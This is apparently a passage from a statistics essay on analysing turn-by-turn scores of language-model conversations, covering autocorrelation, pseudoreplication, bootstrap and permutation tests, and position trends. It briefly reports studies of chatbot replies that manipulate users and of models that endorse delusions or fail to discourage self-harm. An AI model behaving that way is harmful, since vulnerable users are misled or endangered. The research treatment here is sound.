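Bartlett's formula assumes that the two series are unrelated. It suits a test for any correlation, but it can give the wrong width for a confidence interval around a strong correlation, which is why Afyouni and colleagues developed their own formula. Versions that drop the AR(1) assumption need an autocorrelation estimate at every lag, and the estimates at long lags are mostly noise. One common rule keeps only the first n/5 lags, which leaves two lags in a ten-turn conversation.

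Noise sometimes makes the estimated variance of the correlation negative, which is impossible for a true variance. *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series* then follows the usual advice and sets the variance to 1/n, the value for series without autocorrelation. This fallback therefore ignores the autocorrelation that the estimate was meant to account for.

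### Short conversations hide autocorrelation

All these formulas take r as known. In practice, researchers estimate it from the scores, and in short conversations the estimate is too low.

Subtracting the conversation's own average biases the autocorrelation estimate downward. If a run of high scores fills most of a ten-turn conversation, it raises the average, so the scores no longer look high. The deviations must also add up to zero, so a high score at one turn lowers the deviations at the others. For ten independent scores, the ordinary lag-1 estimate therefore averages −0.1 instead of 0. *Bias Correction of Persistence Measures in Fractionally Integrated Models* (2013) likewise reports a larger bias when the mean is estimated from the data than when it is known.

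Kendall, and Marriott and Pope, published approximations to this bias in 1954. Sørbye, Nicolau and Rue (2020), in *Model-based bias correction for short AR(1) and AR(2) processes*, give it as

bias ≈ −(1 + 3r)/n

for maximum likelihood, a standard way of fitting the model. At r = 0.5 and n = 10 the bias is −0.25, so on average the estimate is half the true value. The simplest estimator does slightly worse. Krone, Albers and Timmerman (2015), in *A comparative simulation study of AR(1) estimators in short time series*, give its bias as −(1 + 4r)/n, which turns 0.5 into 0.20. A researcher who takes the 0.25 at face value will credit ten turns with 6.0 effective observations instead of 3.3, and report a standard error about a quarter too small (own calculation).

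Testing whether the autocorrelation differs from zero doesn't help much either. Krone and colleagues simulated series with known autocorrelation and counted how often each of several methods detected it. With ten points, no method detected a positive autocorrelation in as many as 80% of the series, even when the true value was 0.9. Reaching 80% required a true value of about 0.6 or 0.7 with 25 points, and about 0.3 with 100. A non-significant result from one ten-turn conversation is therefore almost no evidence that its turns are independent.

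One might hope that a hundred conversations would fix this. They reduce the random error, but every conversation errs in the same direction. Hamaker and Grasman simulated people with an average carry-over of 0.3, measured on 20 occasions, and analysed them all in one regression after subtracting each person's average:

| People | Bias | 95% intervals containing the true value |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −0.072 | 76% |
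| 50 | −0.071 | 48% |
| 100 | −0.070 | 20% |

Adding more people narrowed the intervals around the wrong value, but lengthening the series shrank the bias, to −0.027 with 50 occasions. Leaving the scores uncentred and giving each person a random intercept kept the bias below 0.01.

Sørbye and colleagues instead correct the estimates, using many simulated series to learn which true value usually lies behind a given estimate. Their software covers series of 10 to 50 points. For a single series of 15 points, the correction nearly eliminated the average bias but made the estimates more variable, and the typical error rose slightly, from 0.263 to 0.286. Averaging over 100 conversations with the same true autocorrelation reduces the variability but not the bias, so the correction would lower the typical error of the average from about 0.08 to 0.03 (own calculation).

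### What differencing does

Many researchers analyze the change from turn to turn, d(t) = s(t) − s(t−1), instead of the score itself. This removes the lasting offset and much of the carry-over, but it also creates negative autocorrelation.

Suppose a model's scores are pure noise around 1 and happen to be 1, 4 and 1. The changes are +3 and −3. The one unusual score enters the first change with a plus sign and the second with a minus sign, so a rise tends to precede a fall. Gallagher, Lund and colleagues (2021), in *Autocovariance Estimation in the Presence of Changepoints*, give the general formula for the autocorrelation of changes. At lag 1 it is

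corr[d(t), d(t+1)] = [2r(1) − r(2) − 1] / [2(1 − r(1))]

For an AR(1) series, r(1) = r and r(2) = r², so the numerator is −(1 − r)² and the expression reduces to −(1 − r)/2. Consecutive changes correlate at −0.5 when r = 0 and at −0.25 when r = 0.5. The correlation approaches zero only as r approaches 1.

Since r = 1 + 2·corr[d(t), d(t+1)], we can estimate the carry-over r from the changes without subtracting a conversation's average, the step that causes the short-series bias. Gallagher and colleagues use this method for series with sudden jumps, because a jump in level affects only one change. In simulated series of 1,000 points with up to ten jumps, their estimates were unbiased and varied less than those from the rival methods.

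For short conversations, one would average the products of consecutive changes and the squared changes over all conversations, then divide the first average by the second. This works only if the scores have no trend and follow an AR(1) model. Suppose the scores combine a persistent part, with variance 1 and carry-over of 0.8, and independent noise of variance 0.5 from reading the activation at a single token. Neighbouring scores then correlate at 0.53, but the method gives 0.23 (own calculation).

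The negative correlation carries over to whole activation vectors. Abrunhosa Rodrigues and Putze (2026), in *Local Temporal Contrasts on Human Motion Data Induce a Latent Geometry*, measure the smoothness of a series of vectors by the cosine of the angle between consecutive steps. The cosine is 1 for steps in the same direction, 0 for steps at right angles and −1 for an exact reversal. They show that for unrelated random vectors in many dimensions the expected cosine is −0.5, rather than the 0 one would naively expect. If most of the variation lies along a few dimensions, the value is somewhat closer to zero, and with normally distributed noise in a single dimension it is −1/3 (own calculation).

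With many dimensions, the models discussed so far give these expected cosines (own calculation, except for the first row):

| How activations depend on earlier turns | Expected cosine |
|---|---|
| Not at all | −0.50 |
| AR(1) with r = 0.5 | −0.25 |
| AR(1) with r = 0.8 | −0.10 |
| Running average of all turns | 0 |

Nothing in any of these models turns back on purpose.

### Reversals in *Geometry of Divergence*

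Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Divergence*, use this same cosine to study why language models fail at long tasks. They took three open models, Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-8B, and four kinds of task. In the maths and coding tasks, the user reveals the problem piece by piece. In the airline and retail tasks, from a benchmark called τ-Bench, the model serves a simulated customer and can look up or change records. At every turn the researchers recorded the activation h(t) at the last token of the user's input, in one middle layer. With v(t) = h(t) − h(t−1), their measure is

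κ(t) = v(t)·v(t−1) / (‖v(t)‖ ‖v(t−1)‖)

They call κ temporal curvature, although a higher value means a straighter path. They averaged κ over each episode (one attempt at a task) and compared successful episodes with failed ones.

For most combinations of task and model, the median κ was negative. Liang and colleagues interpret a negative κ as an update that tends to reverse the previous one, and a κ near zero as an update that does not. This interpretation doesn't hold, because unrelated activations would give a κ of −0.5. A κ of −0.2 therefore means that the path reverses less than it would if the turns were unrelated. In an AR(1) series, −0.2 corresponds to r = 0.6, which is substantial persistence.

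Successful coding episodes are an exception, with a mean κ of +0.096. The expected κ of a stationary AR(1) series is never positive, so the activations in these episodes seem to keep moving in one direction. But the growing context alone could cause this, even if the model isn't reasoning any better.

The comparison between successful and failed episodes is more reliable, because subtraction cancels any baseline the two groups share. Failed episodes had the lower mean κ in all six comparisons. With the smaller and larger Qwen models respectively, the gap was 0.030 and 0.035 for retail and 0.049 and 0.088 for airline. It was 0.047 for maths and 0.148 for coding. Under an AR(1) model, the gap in r is twice the gap in κ, so it lies between 0.06 and 0.30 (own calculation). The natural reading is that activations persist less from turn to turn in failed episodes.

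The difference in κ could still come from the inputs. A last-token activation responds strongly to whatever the model has just read, and failed episodes contain different events. In the airline tasks, 38.9% of three-action stretches from failed episodes included a change to the records, compared with 15.3% from successful ones. More varied inputs would lower κ even if the model handled each input equally well.

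Episode length could also confound the comparison between failed and successful episodes. Liang and colleagues noticed that failed episodes run longer, because of retries and stalls, and that longer paths are "mechanically more curved". They therefore take exactly one activation per turn and index the values by turn. This makes κ at turn 6 comparable between episodes, and they plot the maths results turn by turn in this way, but episode averages can still depend on length. Suppose κ is 0 at turns 2 to 5 and −0.2 from turn 6 on in every episode, successful or failed. With turns numbered from 0, an episode of eight turns averages −0.07 and one of 20 turns averages −0.16 (own calculation). That gap of 0.09 is as large as the largest one they found in the airline tasks. Comparing episodes that are still running at the same turn would avoid this problem.

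Their second measure, the variance slope, also has a baseline problem. It tracks whether the activations seen so far spread out as the episode continues, which Liang and colleagues take as a sign of broader exploration. But in any series with carry-over, the first few points lie close together and later ones have had time to drift apart. For an AR(1) series with r = 0.5, the expected sample variance rises from 50% of the true variance after two turns to 82% after ten (own calculation), even though the true variance is constant. The slope was higher in successful episodes in every comparison, but the difference was not significant in the two airline comparisons. Liang and colleagues conclude that failed paths contract, but they plot slopes standardised within each task, so a negative value only means that the slope is below average, and the slope itself can still be positive.

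None of this affects the practical result. Liang and colleagues let the two Qwen models switch on their slower "thinking" mode whenever κ fell below a threshold. Moving the baseline from 0 to −0.5 changes what a threshold of −0.2 means, but not which turns fall below it. Average success on the airline and retail tasks rose from 24.1% without thinking to 39.6%, with 11.2% fewer tokens. The 39.6% uses the better of the two measures' triggers in each setting, but κ alone reaches 39.4%. Thinking at every turn gives 35.3%. The triggered versions also think on the first two turns, and thinking only on those turns gives 34.9% (own calculations from the reported rates). The trigger itself therefore adds closer to four percentage points than to fifteen.

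It is less clear that the trigger works by detecting failures. The version based on the variance slope switches thinking on when the slope is high, and high slopes were typical of successful episodes, yet this version still averaged 38.1% (own calculation). Perhaps the benefit comes from thinking on only some turns. A trigger that fired equally often, but at random turns, would be a good test of that.

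## False findings from counting turns as independent

The 1,000 scores in the example table give an average about as precise as 180 independent scores would. Analysing them as 1,000 independent scores is pseudoreplication, which means counting repeated measurements of one unit as if each came from a separate unit.

The term "pseudoreplication" comes from ecology. Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, defined it as testing statistically for a treatment effect when the experiment repeats only the measurements and not the treatment, or when the repeats are not independent. Suppose an ecologist fertilises one pond, leaves another alone, and takes 50 water samples from each. The samples can show precisely how much the two ponds differ. But any two ponds differ somewhat, so even 5,000 samples wouldn't show that the fertiliser was responsible. Hurlbert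 reviewed 176 published experiments and found the error in 27% of them, or 48% of those that used statistical tests.

A study that scores one long conversation under a cheerful system prompt and one under a neutral prompt has only one independent replicate per prompt, however many turns it scores. A study with 100 conversations per prompt does repeat the treatment, but pooling the turns is still a mistake because it ignores how much conversations vary. Hurlbert (1993), in *Dragging Statistical Malpractice into the Sunshine*, calls this kind of pooling "sacrificial" pseudoreplication because the analysis sacrifices information that the researcher has.

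Schank and Koehnle, in *Pseudoreplication is a pseudoproblem*, object that pseudoreplication became a criterion for accepting or rejecting papers with very little critical analysis. A study with many turns per conversation should not be thrown away because of it, since an analysis that allows for the dependence between turns in a conversation can use every turn.

### An argument with one false premise

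The 1,000 scores in the example table are not independent, and the standard error of their average is 0.075. Someone whose only mistake was to treat them as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.032 and conclude from the average of 0.12 that the model is almost certainly happier here than in the reference set.

How often would this mislead someone? If the model's true average is zero, the researcher reports an effect whenever chance moves the estimate by about 0.062, which is only 0.83 actual standard errors. That happens 41% of the time, against the 5% that the researcher believes. Longer conversations make it worse (own calculation, with the same mix of lasting offsets and carry-over as before):

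| Turns in each of 100 conversations | Standard error assumed | Actual standard error | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.032 | 0.075 | 41% |
| 20 | 0.022 | 0.070 | 53% |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.065 | 76% |

The standard error calculated by treating turns as independent keeps shrinking as turns accumulate, while the actual one levels off. Researchers who collect more turns therefore become more confident in their results but report false findings more often.

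The same thing happens when researchers send a model one prompt many times and count every answer as independent. The conference abstract *Large Language Model Research Requires Accounting for Correlated Responses* reanalyses a study from the medical journal JAMA and finds that ignoring the correlation between repeated answers led to misleading claims of statistical significance.

### Schessl's 202 conversations

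Schessl measured how much difference this makes in real chat data. The April 2026 version of the study covers 202 conversations that five German-speaking people had with ChatGPT, Deepseek, Gemini and Claude. The conversations contain 11,639 turn pairs (one user message and one reply) in total, with 11 to 507 pairs per conversation and a median of about 36. A Claude model gave every pair three yes-or-no labels, one of which marks replies that manipulate the user. Schessl then computed 66 measures for each pair and correlated them with the labels.

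The 66 measures are all computed from the text and its timestamps, not from activations. They include how far a message's meaning moved from that of the previous message, how well the text compresses, features of its wording, and running totals. Their average lag-1 autocorrelation ranges from 0.057, for a measure of movement between messages, to 0.928, for a running total.

When Schessl pooled all the turn pairs, 81 associations between a measure and a label were significant after a standard adjustment for testing many associations at once. After two corrections for dependence, 47 of them remained significant. Schessl calls the other 34, or 42%, artifacts.

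Schessl also checked the results on 50 held-out conversations. In the 152 exploratory conversations, 74 associations passed the pooled test, and 44 of these also passed the corrections. In the held-out conversations, 25 of those 44 (57%) were significant again in the same direction, compared with 9 of the 30 (30%) that had passed only the pooled test.

Schessl also surveyed 30 papers that report turn-level statistics, published at major AI and language-processing venues between 2020 and 2025. Twenty-six did not mention autocorrelation, correct for it or report an effective sample size. The other four accounted for time dependence in their model design but not in their significance tests. Because the list includes releases of large chat collections, such as LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, whose value hardly depends on a significance test, the survey shows how rarely researchers consider the problem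 but does not measure how many of their findings are wrong.

The 42% depends on the measures, labels and conversations used, so there is no reason to expect the same figure for activation scores. But activation scores also come from many dependent turns inside each conversation, so the same methods for handling that structure apply.

Smoothing a noisy trajectory can make confidence intervals too narrow if they ignore autocorrelation. Schessl replaced one measure with a running average that favours recent turns. The correlation with the manipulation label rose from 0.08 to 0.16, so the smoothing seems to have brought out a real signal. But the measure's autocorrelation also rose, from 0.06 to 0.70. The 95% interval that ignores autocorrelation is 0.142 to 0.178, less than half as wide as Schessl's corrected interval of 0.118 to 0.202.

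### The effective-sample-size test

The simpler of the two corrections replaces the number of turn pairs with an effective number. First compute the measure's lag-1 autocorrelation r within each conversation and average it over conversations. Then shrink n to n_eff with the usual formula for averages, n(1 − r)/(1 + r), and test the pooled correlation ρ between measure and label as if it came from n_eff pairs:

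t = ρ·√(n_eff − 2) / √(1 − ρ²)

A t above about 2 or below about −2 counts as significant. For a measure with an autocorrelation of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.025 with the label, t is 2.70 if all 11,639 pairs count as independent, which is clearly significant. The formula reduces these to 3,880 effective pairs, and t falls to 1.56, which is not significant (own calculation).

This test uses only the measure's autocorrelation, instead of multiplying it by the label's autocorrelation. If the label's autocorrelation is 0.3, the product is 0.15, the effective number of turns is about 8,600, and t is 2.32, so the association passes after all (own calculation).

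*Assessing the Significance of Directed and Multivariate Measures of Linear Dependence* (Cliff, Novelli and colleagues, 2020) correctly states that the ordinary test is valid if either series is serially independent. The product of the two series' autocorrelations is then zero, so the false-positive rate stays at 5%. Schessl is therefore wrong to argue that, with random labels, the pooled test would give false positives about 70% of the time for the most persistent measure.

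So the test is too strict about carry-over. It is also too lenient about lasting differences between conversations, because an autocorrelation computed within each conversation doesn't measure them. Suppose a measure and a label have no carry-over, but 40% of the variance of each lies between conversations. The autocorrelation is then zero, and the test treats all 11,639 pairs as independent. With 202 conversations of equal length, those pairs hold only as much information as about 1,160 independent ones, and the false-positive rate is 54% (own calculation). This may be why both compression measures associated with manipulation failed Schessl's combined procedure despite an autocorrelation of only 0.11.

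### The conversation-level bootstrap

Schessl's other correction does pick up lasting differences. The conversation-level bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling whole conversations:

1. Draw 202 conversations at random from the 202, putting each one back after drawing it. Some come up two or three times, and about 37% don't come up at all (own calculation).
2. Pool all the turns of the drawn conversations and compute the correlation.
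3. Repeat this 2,000 times.
4. Find the share of the 2,000 correlations that are at or below zero and the share at or above zero. Twice the smaller share is the p-value.

The middle 95% of the correlations also gives a confidence interval. Resampling whole conversations keeps each one's offset and carry-over intact, so there is no need to estimate either. Resampling single turns would break up the conversations and give the same overconfident result as the pooled test.

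The method is older than chatbots built on language models. *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, a 2019 paper on speech recognition, compares the error rates of two systems by resampling whole conversations in one dataset and larger blocks of correlated speech in a dataset of meetings. The intervals were about 1.5 and 2 times as wide as those from resampling single utterances. An interval twice as wide means that the utterances gave only as much information as a quarter as many independent ones would (own calculation).

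The method also extends to more complicated designs. The benchmark *Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026) tests models on the same conversations in ten languages. It draws all ten versions of a conversation together because they are not independent. A researcher who replays one script through several models, or scores the same chat along several directions, should likewise keep all the resulting trajectories together.

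The bootstrap needs a fair number of independent units. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* warns that the method looks seductively simple but fails in some circumstances, and having few units is one of them. With five units, a nominal 95% bootstrap interval for the average contains the true value only about 85% of the time (own calculation, with normally distributed data).

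Schessl's study also has five people. Each has favourite topics and a way of writing, and some may provoke manipulative replies more than others. If one person writes long messages and also gets most of the manipulative replies, message length will correlate with manipulation across dozens of conversations, and resampling conversations won't show that the correlation comes from one person. Conversations are adequate units for a claim about these five people, but for a claim about chatbot users in general, the people may be the true units, and five is too few to say much.

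Conversations with simulated users may not be independent either. Lu and colleagues ran 100 conversations per domain for each pairing of models, but each set of 100 came from only five written personas. The more the personas affect the scores, the further the effective sample size falls from 100 toward five.

### What failing a correction means

Schessl's study counted an association as surviving only if it passed both corrections. This protects against false positives but also discards real associations, and the 42% figure doesn't show how many of the discarded associations were real.

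In the earlier example, the measure has an autocorrelation of 0.5 and the label has 0.3. If many such measures each had a real association with the label, strong enough for a correct test to detect 80% of the time, the one-series formula would detect only 45% of them. Of the associations that pass the pooled test, 48% would fail the one-series correction, even though all of them are real (own calculation).

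The held-out conversations support the same conclusion. If the 30 associations that failed correction had all been chance results, about 2.5% of them, or fewer than one, should have been significant again in the same direction. Nine were (own calculation). Some of these may reflect habits of the same few users, who could appear in both sets, but it's unlikely that nearly all 30 were noise.

The gap between 57% and 30% also doesn't show that the corrections pick out the true findings. Strong associations are more likely both to pass any demanding test and to replicate, so lowering the significance threshold of the pooled test might have produced a similar gap. The 74 associations are themselves not independent, because they come from the same conversations and from overlapping measures.

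For the manipulation label, all three rolling-window measures survived with an autocorrelation of 0.91, while both compression measures failed with 0.11. This doesn't fit Schessl's claim that autocorrelation is "the decisive factor" in which findings survive. Some of the published values are also inconsistent. One interaction measure has a correlation of 0.032 and 1,317 effective observations, which gives a p-value of 0.25 (own calculation), but the paper lists 0.072, supposedly the larger of the two corrected p-values.

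The paper's abstract reports a revised analysis that addresses some of these problems. It uses a two-series formula and states that the data came from four users, one of whom supplied 79.1% of the turn pairs. Of the 65 associations that pass the pooled screening, 30 (46%) fail the corrected analysis. In simulations with no real association, the pooled test gave false positives in up to 71% of cases when both series were dependent, compared with at most 6.2% for the new procedure. On three public collections with human labels, though, the pooled and corrected results nearly always agreed, with failure rates of 0%, 0% and 5.3%. Pooling turns can therefore produce many false findings or very few, and a researcher can't tell which without running the corrected analysis.

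### Series that wander together

So far both series have varied around a fixed level. False correlations become much more common when they trend or wander.

In 1926 the statistician Udny Yule used the term "nonsense correlations" for correlations between unrelated series that both change steadily over time. Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, recalls Yule's example, a correlation between the death rate and the share of marriages conducted by the Church of England. Both fell over the same decades, and any two steadily falling series correlate strongly. Similarly, if a model's happiness score falls steadily over ten turns, it will correlate with anything else that steadily rises or falls over those turns, such as the battery level of the user's phone. The economists Clive Granger and Paul Newbold described the same problem for regressions between economic series in 1974.

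No shared trend is necessary. A random walk adds a fresh random step to its previous value each time:

s(t) = s(t−1) + e(t)

A random walk is the AR(1) model with r = 1. It doesn't tend to return to any fixed level, so it can stay on one side of its average for most of a conversation. Two unrelated walks may each cross their averages only once or twice. If those crossings happen to fall close together, all the turns before and after them appear to be evidence of a relationship, even though the pattern comes from a single coincidence.

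Strong carry-over between turns has a similar effect even when the scores don't follow a random walk. *Pitfalls of Climate Network Construction* (2022) shows how much it increases the variance of the correlation between two independent AR(1) series. The variance is 9.5 times what it would be for independent observations when both series have a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.9, and 19.5 times when both have 0.95. In long series, an ordinary test then gives a false positive 53% of the time in the first case and 66% in the second (own calculation).

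Neuroscientists have run into this problem with data much like activation scores. They record a neuron over hundreds of trials, reduce each trial to one number, and correlate these numbers with something about the animal's behaviour. The recordings drift for many reasons, such as an electrode that slowly moves. Meijer (2021), in *Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price*, compared about 40,000 publicly available recordings of mouse neurons with the prices of Bitcoin and Ethereum at the time. About 70% of the neurons correlated significantly with one of the prices, and about 35% still did under the Bonferroni correction, which sets a far stricter threshold to allow for the number of tests.

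Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, raised this problem for the many studies reporting that neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, track how much reward an animal expects from each of two actions. Expected reward changes slowly as the animal learns, and firing rates also drift slowly. They simulated neurons whose firing rates followed a random walk, and the standard analysis classified 42% of them as tracking the value of one action, the same percentage as for simulated neurons that did track a value. The percentage expected by chance was slightly under 10%.

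They then matched real recordings with simulated values that had nothing to do with the animals. The analysis found value-tracking in 36% of neurons from a monkey's motor cortex, 23% from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats, and 43% from the basal ganglia (the group of regions that includes the striatum) of rats. Doubling the number of trial blocks didn't help. For random walks, more trials increase the share of false findings, because the threshold for significance keeps falling while the chance correlations don't shrink.

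Harris shows that testing predictions on held-out data also often fails to prevent false findings. He simulated ten drifting neurons over 200 trials and an unrelated behaviour that also drifted. When he fitted a prediction on a random nine tenths of the trials, it predicted the remaining tenth better than chance in all 1,000 simulations. Holding out consecutive blocks of trials still gave 92% false positives, and predicting later trials from earlier ones gave 61%. A probe trained on some turns of a conversation and tested on the others carries the same risk, so the test turns have to come from other conversations.

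Removing the dependence before testing doesn't always prevent false findings either. Harris fitted a first-order autoregressive model to each series and analysed only the residuals, but still found too many false positives because the drifts didn't follow that model. Schessl advises preferring turn-to-turn changes over levels, which reduces the autocorrelation, but the changes still need a test that treats each conversation as a unit.

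### Exchanging whole conversations

Harris defines a correlation between two time series as a relationship that holds consistently across repeats of the experiment, not just across the time points of one session. We can therefore test whether a model's happiness scores track its own mood ratings by checking whether the scores from one conversation match that conversation's ratings better than they match another conversation's.

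Harris calls this test session permutation. It computes the association between scores and ratings in each conversation and adds up the results. It then reassigns the ratings, as whole series, to randomly chosen other conversations and computes the sum again. After a thousand reassignments, the p-value is the share of sums at least as large as the real one. If happiness scores and ratings both fall in every conversation, the mismatched pairs will correlate strongly too, so the real sum won't be unusually large. Harris recommends at least five sessions, which allow 120 different pairings. In his simulations, the test had the correct false-positive rate.

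Shuffling turns within a conversation is not a valid substitute because it destroys the autocorrelation of the shuffled series. It therefore estimates how large the correlation would be if one series had no autocorrelation, as the ordinary test does. In one such check, Schessl found 1,408 significant associations within single conversations, compared with an average of 540 after shuffling the labels inside each conversation. The shuffled labels lack the autocorrelation of the real ones, so 540 probably underestimates how many chance would produce, and the ratio of 2.6 is probably too high.

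Conversations can be exchanged only if their series are equally long. *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice*, a study that uses the test, cuts every session to the length of the shortest. Doing the same with Schessl's data would leave 11 turn pairs per conversation. The conversations should also be of the same kind. If a study mixes coding help with talks about bereavement, the scores and ratings of each conversation will match simply because both are low in the conversations about bereavement. Exchanging only within a domain reduces this problem, and subtracting each conversation's average from both series limits the test to whether they move together from turn to turn.

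The test also has less statistical power. When Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein applied it to simulated neurons that truly tracked a value, it detected 29% of them, down from 42%. When they applied it to an earlier set of recordings from rats' basal ganglia, the share of apparent value neurons fell from 32% to 3.6%, and they concluded that the evidence for such neurons was insufficient.

Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) replied in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* with data from 383 sessions with rats. Stricter tests also lowered the number of value neurons in their data, but with session permutation the number remained above chance in several regions, including parts of the striatum. They also found that session permutation can be too strict. In their experiments, the side with the higher expected reward always switched between blocks of about 40 trials, so the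 expected rewards in one session closely resembled those in another, or their mirror image. Swapping sessions then changes little, so the test can miss a real relationship. The test would have the same problem with conversations that all follow one script of user messages.

When the researcher controls one of the series, a pseudosession test is a better option. Suppose the program inserts an upsetting message at a randomly chosen turn of each conversation. The researcher can redraw the positions many times by the same random rule, recompute the effect for each redraw, and compare the real effect with the results. This test is valid however strongly the scores drift, and *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* uses it for the side on which a stimulus appears. If the program chooses its messages partly in response to the model's earlier replies, simple redrawing no longer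 works. *Conditional Randomization Tests for Behavioral and Neural Time Series* (Harris and Miller, 2023) describes a version for that case.

With ten possible positions, a single conversation can't give a p-value below 0.1. Two conversations have 100 combinations of positions, so together they can give a p-value as low as 0.01 (own calculation).

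## Trends with turn position and context length

Two unrelated series will correlate if both rise or fall over a conversation, so a researcher needs to know why activation scores trend. Suppose the average happiness score in the example table falls from 0.4 at turn 1 to −0.4 at turn 10. The model's "mood" may have worsened, or the drop may come from differences between the first and tenth replies that are unrelated to mood.

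### Quantities that grow together

As turn position increases, so does context length, because every turn adds tokens. The share of the context that the model itself wrote usually grows too. In a chat with a system prompt of 500 tokens, user messages of 50 and replies of 200, the numbers are (own calculation):

| Before reply number | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context length (tokens) | 550 | 800 | 1,550 | 2,800 |
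| Model's share of the context | 0% | 25% | 52% | 64% |

The model's share rises quickly and then flattens, while context length grows steadily, so the shape of a trend is weak evidence of its cause.

Turn position and context length are hard to separate by regression in ordinary chats. If turns average 300 tokens with a standard deviation of 150, the two correlate at 0.93 over ten turns. A regression that includes both then gives each slope a standard error 2.6 times as large as it would be if they were uncorrelated. Varying turn length between conversations makes them much easier to separate. If half the conversations have turns of 100 tokens and the other half have turns of 500, the correlation drops to 0.57 and the standard errors are only 1.2 times as large (own calculation). However, a model told to answer briefly may also answer in a different tone.

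Padding avoids this problem by putting filler text before the conversation, which lengthens the context without changing the turns. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark for persona changes in long coding sessions, uses a filler baseline. But filler is never perfectly neutral. For example, twenty pages of encyclopedia text may well make a model more formal.

*AMEL* (2026) uses a neater control to test whether a model's earlier verdicts bias its later ones. The same test item follows 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier judgments, which are either 90% "yes", 90% "no", or evenly split. The difference between the balanced history and no history measures the effect of length and format, and the difference between balanced and one-sided histories of the same length measures the effect of content.

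Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, varied how much of a real chat a model saw before replying. They selected windows of up to 20 messages from the transcripts of 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. They replayed these windows to newer models, keeping the original replies in the context throughout, and had a judge model mark whether each new reply showed behaviors such as endorsing a delusion. They then put N earlier messages from the same conversation before each window, and kept only the samples that had exactly N such messages available. A given window therefore ends with the same user message at every N. With 350 extra messages, the rate at which GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

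A longer history from such a conversation also contains more delusional replies for the model to imitate. The researchers therefore fitted a regression with two variables:

y = α + β_d·(N/100) + β_p·(p/0.1) + error

With the share of earlier chatbot replies that showed the same behavior held fixed, another 100 messages raised the rate of relationship behaviors, such as romantic talk, by about 6 percentage points and that of delusional behaviors by about 4. They lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about 4 points and made no clear difference to sycophancy or to helping with harm.

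β_d may reflect the content of the extra messages as well as context length. These messages come from the same troubled conversation, so they also add the user's beliefs and an affectionate tone, which p doesn't measure. And because N counts messages, turn position and the number of tokens still rise together. Padding the same windows with 100 messages from an ordinary chat would isolate length better.

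### The position part of an activation

Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, split each activation into four parts:

h(c,t) = μ + pos(t) + ctx(c) + resid(c,t)

The global mean μ is the average over all texts and positions. The position part pos(t) is the average at position t over all texts, minus μ. The context part ctx(c) is the average of text c over all its positions, minus μ. The remainder resid(c,t) is what is left after subtracting these three parts. Song and Zhong took t to be the token's place in the text, but the same split works with conversations as c and turns as t.

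Projecting onto a direction preserves sums, so the score splits in the same way, and its parts can be calculated from a table of scores. For example, two conversations with scores 3, 1, 2 and 1, 1, −2 have an overall mean of 1. The averages at the three turns are 2, 1 and 0, so the position parts are +1, 0 and −1. The conversations average 2 and 0, so their context parts are +1 and −1. The last score of the first conversation, 2, is the sum of the overall mean (1), the position part (−1), the context part (+1) and a remainder of 1.

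The size of the position part depends heavily on the model. Song and Zhong measured it relative to the whole activation after subtracting μ. On web text the ratio was 0.84 for GPT-2, which adds a position vector to every token at the input, and 0.14 for Llama 2, which doesn't. The position parts traced a smooth curve within roughly ten dimensions, and similar curves appeared in the models that the researchers tested on unfamiliar text or random tokens.

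Activations that change smoothly with position can produce a smooth trend in the scores. Suppose position moves the activation 20 units between turn 1 and turn 10, and scores vary between conversations with a standard deviation of 1. If the cosine of the angle between the "happy" direction and this movement is 0.05, the average score shifts by a full standard deviation with no change in mood. A random direction in 3,584 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.017, which would shift the average score by 0.33 (own calculation). A contrast direction can align more closely with the movement than a random one. If the happy replies used to build it were shorter than the sad ones, their tokens sat at earlier positions on average, and subtracting the sad activations from the happy ones leaves some of that difference in the direction.

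Neutral conversations can help estimate this part of the trend. The researcher collects conversations on topics that give the model no reason to become happier or sadder, matches them to the study's conversations in number of turns and length, and averages their scores at each turn. The average at each turn of the study's own conversations is unsuitable because it also includes any real drift they share.

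Suppose scores fall by 0.8 in the study conversations and by 0.5 in the neutral ones, leaving a fall of 0.3 to explain. With 100 conversations of each kind and the same mix of offset and carry-over as before, this difference has a standard error of 0.155. It is therefore 1.9 standard errors from zero, whereas the raw fall of 0.8 was more than seven standard errors from zero. With 25 neutral conversations instead of 100, the standard error of the difference grows to 0.245 (own calculation), so a small neutral set can easily become the main source of uncertainty.

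### Where position comes from

Position itself may matter less in current chatbots than these numbers suggest. Many open models use rotary position embeddings, which give attention the distance between two tokens but not the absolute position of either. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) found that attention in three such models still depends on absolute position, and traced this to two sources.

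A token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Its attention weights add up to 1, so the third token divides its attention among three tokens and the 300th among 300. The residual stream also contains position-dependent content, part of which comes from the first token. Since the first token can attend only to itself, its activation is identical in every text that begins with the same start marker, which gives later tokens a fixed reference point.

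Attention scores depended on absolute position mainly at the very beginning of the text. For the first five tokens, adding absolute position to a regression on distance raised the R² for attention scores by 0.25 to 0.31. The gain was under 0.02 for tokens 25 to 50 and 0.003 beyond token 200. In the Llama model, random tokens gave about the same average as natural text. A system prompt is usually much longer than 25 tokens, so most of this effect should end before the first reply. The experiments covered attention in short texts, and small effects could still accumulate through the layers. But if neutral conversations show a strong trend over ten turns, the growing text is a more likely cause than position itself.

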